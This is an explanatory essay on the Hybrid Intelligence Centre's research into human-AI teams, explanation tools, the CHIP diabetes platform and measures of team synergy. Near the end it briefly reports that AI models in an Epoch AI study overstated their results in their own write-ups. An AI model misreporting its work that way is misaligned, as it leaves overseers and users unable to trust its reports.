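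Explanations can also fail before they reach a user. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, to the networks trained on the pensioners' benefit. Both tools estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP's results were a useful warning, because sex and type of patient were missing from the 20 most influential features, although both matter under the rule.

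SHAP ranked distance and type of patient as highly influential for the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, as they should be. Yet this network scored only 64% on the special test for the distance condition, because it used the right information in the wrong way. A list of influential features cannot reveal this kind of error, so a user who saw the list would have had good reason to place mistaken trust in the network.

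The experiment counts against the agenda's general statement, although it involved no users and so does not measure over-reliance. Whether an explanation helps someone spot a wrong decision depends on what it reveals as well as how carefully the person reads it. Researchers connected to the Centre now treat excessive trust as a problem in its own right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) addresses the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems. Neerincx also co-wrote the agenda.

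At HHAI 2026, Giacomo Zamprogno, Laura Capella and Ilaria Tiddi presented a practical response: frictional interfaces for scientists' language models, as a way to achieve "trust calibration", according to VU Amsterdam. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability, whereas the agenda's question was how explanations could improve trust. An interface might ask scientists for their own answer before it shows the model's. This gives them something to compare the model's answer with, but it takes time, and people may click through an obstacle that they meet too often. The contribution was a workshop abstract, so it is better evidence of where the research is heading than of whether friction works.

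### What experts found lacking in diabetes products

Calibrated trust is important in health care, where a patient may act on a machine's advice for years. The Centre's researchers chose type 2 diabetes as an application because changes in diet, exercise and other habits can prevent the disease or make it milder. Patients have to keep up those changes with help from doctors, coaches and family.

Dudzik, van der Waa and colleagues (2024), in *Viewpoint*, report on three design sessions of four hours each. The participants were two general practitioners, two lifestyle coaches, three diabetes researchers, four representatives of health-care IT companies and two interaction designers, with four researchers in human-AI interaction guiding the sessions. The authors then drew four challenges from the discussions:

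- **Involvement.** Developers need to involve the people affected throughout a product's life. Preconceptions get in the way, for example when technologists wrongly assume that doctors dislike technology.
- **Engagement.** Patients tend to lose interest once a product is no longer new. Many products also demand more digital skill and health knowledge than their users have.
- **Knowledge.** About 15,000 publications on the subject appeared in 2022 alone. Developers struggle to keep up, and health professionals are too busy to do it for them.
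- **Conflicting interests.** Patients, relatives, professionals and care providers depend on one another but want different things. A provider may want to cut costs while a doctor is trying to save time.

No patients took part, which Dudzik and colleagues call a major limitation. They also write that a focus group at the start of a project is consultation, not participation, a criticism that applies to their own sessions. The list is a reasonable account of what professionals see going wrong, but patients might have added other problems, such as being tired of advice.

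One of the article's suggestions is that the AI could give professionals timely information about a patient before a consultation, instead of advising the patient directly. The professional would remain responsible for the advice and could catch some of the system's mistakes. In *Expert Insights on Conversational AI Systems as an Information Intermediary for Patients*, Chen, van Gent and colleagues explored a related idea, a conversational system that passes information between patients and health-care providers. Their evidence also came from experts.

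### How CHIP handles a conversation

The Centre's software for this work is CHIP, the Collaborative Hybrid Intelligence Platform. *Collaborative hybrid intelligence platform CHIP* (den Hengst, Alaka and Kamphorst, 2026) presents it as a tool for researchers, who can replace one of its six modules without changing the others. Suppose a patient called Ella types that she enjoys swimming.

1. The chat interface sends her name, the sentence and the time to the knowledge extractor.
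2. The extractor uses fixed rules and language-processing techniques to turn the sentence into a triple, a small statement with a subject, a relation and an object: Ella, enjoys, swimming.
3. The knowledge store keeps the triple in a graph of facts about Ella, next to a graph of general knowledge about diabetes.
4. The reasoner queries the store and applies its rules to decide whether to ask a question or give advice. If it needs to know how often Ella swims, it asks.
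5. The response generator turns that decision into a sentence, by default with a template, and the interface shows it to Ella.

The sixth module, a logger, keeps records that researchers can analyse later.

This design makes CHIP easier to check than a single neural network, because a researcher can look up the facts and rules that led to a recommendation. But the reasoner can apply its rules correctly and still give bad advice if the extractor gets a fact wrong, for example by missing a "not" and recording that Ella enjoys swimming when she said she doesn't. Researchers can replace the templates with a language model such as Gemini. This makes the replies more natural, but someone would also have to check that the wording matches the reasoner's output.

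CHIP does not yet settle the conflicts that the experts described. den Hengst and colleagues give the example of a dietitian who recommends smaller portions, a general practitioner who wants the patient to eat less refined sugar, and carers who think neither will work without a daily routine. They suggest using CHIP to study how to weigh such views. So far, only the person receiving support can use the chat interface, not clinicians or relatives, so the collaboration in CHIP's name is still mostly planned.

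### What remains to be tested with patients

Most of the work with CHIP so far has been technical. At HHAI 2024, Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues demonstrated how a system can use dialogue to record a user's characteristics in a knowledge graph (*Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*). A master's student at the VU used synthetic data to study ways of extracting triples from conversations about diabetes. Other students, in Delft, studied how to detect patients who misreport their diet or exercise and how a system should respond.

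The work on misreporting raises the problem of norms again, in a practical form. A false report can lead to bad advice, so there is a medical reason to detect it. But patients may not want a support system that checks whether they are lying, and it is unclear whether the system should tell their doctor. The platform's makers recognise that automated coaching can affect people's autonomy or stigmatise them, and they propose user studies to inform the ethical debate.

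Den Hengst and colleagues report no trial of CHIP with patients, and they wrote the sample conversation in their article as an illustration. They say the platform makes user studies possible, including studies of whether explanations affect trust and whether patients follow the advice. There is also no evidence yet on whether patients would keep using CHIP after the novelty wears off. The robot Hero held children's attention for two months, but an adult with diabetes would need support for far longer, and the measure of success would be their health.

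## The case for human-AI teams over autonomous AI

The Centre wants CHIP to help patients, relatives and doctors work together, not to replace the doctors. This reflects its broader view that researchers should aim for human-AI teams more than for autonomous AI that does a whole task without a person. In his 2020 essay for Amsterdam Data Science, Van Harmelen argued that the "replacement modus" of AI is socially unattractive and makes little scientific sense. The first objection is a value judgement, while the second depends on facts about people and machines, which can change.

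### Three claims about facts and one about values

The factual case for teams starts from the different strengths of people and machines. Akata and colleagues write that people handle probabilities badly, think too short-term and favour evidence for what they already believe, and that machines could help them correct for this. But in a June 2022 talk, covered in Amsterdam Economic Board's *Why don't humans and machines get along?*, van Harmelen said that AI generalises poorly beyond its training data. His examples were facial recognition trained on white faces and medical software trained on images from one manufacturer's scanner.

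According to the agenda, machines lack common sense, the ability to collaborate and a grasp of norms. Van Harmelen told Ammodo that people follow countless unspoken rules, such as letting someone finish talking, which are obvious to them but hard for a computer.

Akata and colleagues call AI systems "idiots savants" that match experts in a very narrow range. They want experts in the loop because users may overestimate that range.

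The value judgement is that "we do not want to be ruled by machines and their decisions". Someone could hold this view even if machines made better decisions than people in every field. Each of the factual claims, however, could be true of AI in 2020 but false of later systems.

The factual case also has a gap, because different strengths do not guarantee that a combination will work. Van Harmelen's essay compares human and artificial intelligence to the flight of birds and aeroplanes, which fly differently, but that difference is no reason to combine them. He also told the 2022 audience that after machines had beaten people at chess, teams of people and machines beat the machines. That was true for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

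### What the failed forecasts show

Van Harmelen often supports his case by citing failed predictions that AI would replace people. His slides quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. They also quote Elon Musk, who guessed in 2015 that fully autonomous cars were about three years away.

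Both men were wrong about the date. Hinton made his prediction in late 2016, and hospitals still employ radiologists in 2026. Driverless cars have come further. Most cars still need a driver, but the American company Waymo has carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, first in Phoenix and later in other cities.

A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that a task needs a person. In an interview with Ammodo, Van Harmelen says that American researchers in the 1960s predicted a computer would beat the world chess champion within five years. A computer did so in 1997. The forecasts about radiologists are better evidence of how much a job involves beyond the part a machine does well.

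### A microscope that the surgeon has to adapt to

The Centre's clearest example of what a machine needs to be a good partner comes from microsurgery. In 2020 Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam, bought a robotic microscope, the Modus V. Dalibor Vasilic, a plastic surgeon there, said at the time that the possibilities were endless. Two years later he told van Harmelen, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it". He complained that it did not know his plan or what he would do next.

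The Modus V is a camera on a robotic arm that shows the operation on a large screen. It can follow the surgeon's instruments and adjust its focus without anyone touching it, according to *Preliminary experience with a digital robotic exoscope in cranial and spinal surgery*, which reports on eight operations in Helsinki in 2018. It also responds to spoken commands, such as to turn ten degrees to the right.

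A team member would need fewer commands. When a surgeon has finished clearing tissue and reaches for a needle to stitch a nerve, an assistant who knows the operation would zoom in before the first stitch, and zoom out when the surgeon needs to see more of the wound. To do the same, the camera would have to recognise the stage of the operation and predict what the surgeon intends. Van Harmelen told Ammodo in 2023 that this was the goal.

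The Centre does not appear to have published any results on microsurgery. About a year and a half after the Ammodo interview, VU Amsterdam reported that the Rotterdam surgeons wanted to control the camera with AI that understands medical language. That would make it easier to instruct the camera, but it would still act only when instructed.

Other groups have published more. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review, describes a camera system that learned surgeons' preferences. As it learned, operations became shorter and surgeons corrected the camera less often. Another system recognised surgeons' gestures with 80% accuracy, which reduced the need for voice commands. Researchers at Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern, worked with the optics company Zeiss on an AI-driven microscope assistant. In 2025, they published a successful test on a phantom, a model used in place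 of a patient, and were planning clinical trials.

Vasilic's complaint also applies to other machines. According to *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (2026), operating rooms still have to adapt to the surgical robots they use. In that study a humanoid robot held the endoscope, but a person controlled it remotely and provided the perception and anticipation that Vasilic found missing in his microscope.

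### Measuring whether a team is better

Whether a human-AI team is worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. Let H, A and T be the performance scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, where higher is better.

- Augmentation means that T > H.
- Synergy means that T > max(H, A), the higher of the two solo scores.

If the person scores 70, the AI 85 and the team 80, the team does better than the person but worse than the AI, so there is augmentation without synergy, as with the doctor and the tumour program. For the microscope the two standards are the same, since a camera cannot perform surgery by itself.

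*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives real examples from a study that used the same design and pool of participants, and equally accurate AI, for several tasks. The table shows two of these examples next to the invented one.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 85 | 80 | Yes | No |
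| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Participants were good at identifying birds, so they could tell when to overrule the AI. When judging hotel reviews, they did only slightly better than guessing, and some of their corrections made the result worse.

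The examples come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how the person, the AI and the team each performed. The 74 papers they selected from 5,126 contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

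On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.23). So there was augmentation without synergy, as in the invented example. The averages conceal large differences between experiments:

- When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).
- Teams lost performance when they had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), although with only 34 results it could have been chance.
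- Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference.

Teams showed synergy on tasks where people were still better than the machine. This result is awkward for the Centre because there are fewer such tasks as AI improves.

The studies used mostly older kinds of AI, but the pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second effect size is based on only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. This effect size is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it does not show that teams have got worse.

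This time, explanations were associated with more augmentation. Teams also did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. In most of the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to accept it. Dividing the work may be a better design, and it is closer to what Vasilic wants from his microscope. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain.

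A defender of teams can reply that synergy is the wrong standard where the law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, and augmentation is then the comparison that matters. But the team can still perform worse than the AI alone, as it does by five points in the invented example. Some people would accept that loss to keep a human in charge, but they should know how large it is.

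An AI partner's popularity also does not show that the team works well. In *Human–AI collaboration*, a 2026 experiment in which people played a decision game alongside AI agents, participants preferred agents that let them contribute meaningfully. An agent's productivity was a poor predictor of their preferences, and they disliked falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it.

### Science as a test case

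Science is a good test of the factual claims because the Centre is building an AI assistant for scientists. Around early 2025, van Harmelen told VU Amsterdam that AI already did quite well at reviewing literature and analysing data, and had improved greatly at supporting writing. He said it still could not formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments, but might in the future.

Three other Centre researchers, Zamprogno, Tiddi and Verheij, assessed 47 existing systems against the four CARE properties in *Autonomous Research Assistants for Hybrid Intelligence* (2025). None had all four, and 16 had none. Thirty-one were passive, meaning that the user could only start or stop them. Only three could take the initiative as well as respond. Seventeen were meant to help develop hypotheses, but they were usually tested on whether they could predict hypotheses that scientists already knew.

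AI has since done far more in mathematics than van Harmelen's remark suggests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

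The proof makes it harder to believe that people will provide the insight while machines do the routine work, though it does not strictly contradict van Harmelen, since Riemann supplied the hypothesis and no experiment was necessary. It may also be the best example so far of what the Centre means by hybrid intelligence, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. That depends on whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance, which we cannot determine from the proof itself.

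AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The agents worked alone, so the index doesn't measure how well a human-AI team would do. But it does show that A is rising quickly, and a team has to improve just as fast to stay ahead.

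People still add something to research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but neither fully solved the task. AI can now design and run experiments, contrary to what van Harmelen said, but in this case people had much better ideas. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which supports the Centre's claim that users need experts to avoid overrating a system.

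An earlier study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight areas of science. The agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the records, and revised a belief after evidence contradicted it in only 26%. They showed the same pattern even when given most of a successful solution. However, the models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all now out of date. The choice of model affected performance far more than the software around it, so newer models may well reason better.

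### If AI keeps improving

Van Harmelen has acknowledged how fast the field is moving. In *Interview with Frank van Harmelen on the Future of Generative AI* (Fill, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026), he advises young researchers not to ignore generative AI or dwell on its silly mistakes. He says AI agents excite him as a scientist, because they can act and learn from the consequences, but scare him as a citizen. He considers the technology inherently unreliable because its algorithms are probabilistic, and thinks it irresponsible to let agents take actions that may be irreversible.

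This is a good reason for caution about agents that move money or delete files, but "inherently" goes too far. Claude is a probabilistic model too, and its proof of the Riemann hypothesis is reliable because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Van Harmelen similarly recommends symbolic rules that limit what a neural network may do, such as a rule against prescribing a certain drug to pregnant women. Since these safeguards are not people, his remedy could make autonomous AI safer as well as improve teams, at least where someone can write down what counts as a mistake.

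In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) offer a reply that depends less on the machines' faults. They give three reasons for keeping people involved and ask which would still hold if AI improved further. The argument from complementary strengths may not, because a machine could acquire the human ability or get the same result another way. The value of taking part would still be a reason, because a doctor has to be able to authorise a treatment for which she is responsible, and a student who works through a proof learns something that she would not learn by being given it.

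Their third reason is that people often do not know exactly what they want until they see some options. Someone choosing a design might care equally about quality and cost at first, then find that the costs hardly differ and decide to prioritise quality. The AI could not have optimised for that preference because the person had not formed it yet.

Fourati and colleagues give the Centre a case for human-AI teams that does not require people to be better than machines at anything. Their case is more modest than the Centre's own, because it allows for human involvement as slight as an occasional approval or a choice between alternatives. A person who picks one of three finished designs has helped to set the goal, but has hardly taken part in the reciprocal teamwork described in the agenda.

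### Can a designed product be a teammate?

Some critics object to the idea of human-AI teamwork. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that collaborators must have similar status and be able to act intentionally and bear responsibility. According to the summary in CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but people always choose the goal. The people who choose it may not be the ones who work with the machine. An employer will usually own an office worker's AI "colleague", so Evans and her co-authors call AI at work an extension of capital, not of labour.

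Suppose a hospital sets a surgical camera to encourage shorter operations. The surgeon may think of it as an assistant that shares her aim of a good repair, but it also serves the hospital's aim of treating more patients. Calling the camera a "teammate" makes that conflict easier to miss. Sedlakova (2026) is similarly concerned that human concepts shift in meaning when people apply them to AI and create misleading expectations of what it can do. The Centre ought to take this seriously because it argues that people overrate AI, and calling a narrow system a partner could make them overrate it more.

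One reply is that calling AI a tool can hide problems that arise when people and machines work together. According to *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, a person and a machine can each act correctly and still cause harm together, so designers should make sure each monitors the other. For example, a nurse and a dosing program might each reasonably increase the same dose, and the patient would get too much. This is a good argument for studying the pair as a unit, though it does not show that the program is the nurse's peer.

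The Centre can also stop calling AI a partner and keep most of its programme. Akata and colleagues write about promoting machines from tools to partners, but they also call AI systems "cognitive prostheses", a term that does not imply collaboration. Augmentation and synergy can be measured whatever the machine is called. The claim of reciprocity would be weaker, because a machine that offers help before anyone asks may be useful without returning a favour. Vasilic's complaint would still stand, since he wants a microscope that anticipates his next move and could call that a very good tool.
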